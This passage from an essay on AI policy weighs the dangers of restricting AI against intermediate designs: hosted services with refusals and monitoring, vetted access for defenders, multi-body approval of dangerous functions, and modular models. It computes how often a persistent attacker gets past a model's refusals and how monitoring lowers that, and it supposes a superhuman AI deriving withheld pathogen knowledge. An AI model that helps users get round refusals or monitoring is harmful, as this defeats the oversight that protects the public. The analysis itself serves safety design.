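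Restrictions can also create dangers. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause on AI development could require a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move the work into the armed forces, with less public oversight. In a scenario published on Windows on Theory, the US government stops all public releases after a terrorist attack that used AI. Only laboratories and security agencies have the best models, China begins a secret programme, and each side fears the other until one strikes first.

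### Designs in between

Less extreme designs could preserve many of the benefits of openness.

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service for everyone, with safeguards | Most advice, tutoring, software and help for businesses | Some legitimate biology and security work, full privacy, and independence from the company |
| Full capability for vetted defenders and researchers | Most medical research and the repair of widely used software | Help for defenders whom nobody has vetted, and discoveries by outsiders |
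| Shared control of the most dangerous functions | Nearly all other uses, for everyone | Speed and privacy in the controlled fields |

**A hosted service for everyone** would deliver most of the quick benefits. Barak thinks companies can offer even very capable models this way if they both refuse dangerous requests and monitor use. An attacker with a 5% chance of getting past a refusal on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. If each attempt also has a 10% chance of exposing him, his chance of succeeding before anyone catches him falls to about 31%. Monitoring works only if the company acts on what it finds.

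Monitoring also reduces privacy. Zuckerberg wants a mode where even Meta cannot see what people ask, but he also wants companies to help the police identify people who misuse AI, and it would be hard to do both for the same conversation. Barak's compromise is to let other AIs read the conversations under strict rules about what they may report, without letting any human see the data. Users would have to trust the company to follow those rules and to keep the service open. Competition would make users less dependent on any one company, unless a government ordered all of them to close their services.

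**Full access for vetted defenders** is the idea behind Project Glasswing. It suits medical researchers and large software makers, whose fixes reach everyone else. It does less for a small hospital that has to defend its own programs. Whoever does the vetting can also favour friends or exclude critics, though published criteria and a right of appeal would help prevent this. Barak also warns that a model's failures may go unnoticed when only a few people use it, whereas millions of users would expose more of them.

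**Shared control** would leave ordinary uses open to everyone but require several independent bodies to approve the most dangerous ones, such as designing new pathogens. Suppose there are five bodies, any three can approve a request, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one body decides alone. The 0.9% figure assumes that the bodies are independent. If one government appoints all five, they may offer little more protection than a single body.

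Meta has taken a small step in this direction by letting its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models, though Zuckerberg still controls the company. Altman and Pachocki go further and want an international organisation that could help countries slow AI development together when necessary. It would need members from countries that distrust one another, which would make abuse harder but would also slow its decisions.

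None of these controls would work once the full model's weights were released. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer. If a developer could confine knowledge of pathogens to one module and leave that module out of the published version, people could own the rest of the AI. However, a superhuman AI might still work out the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.
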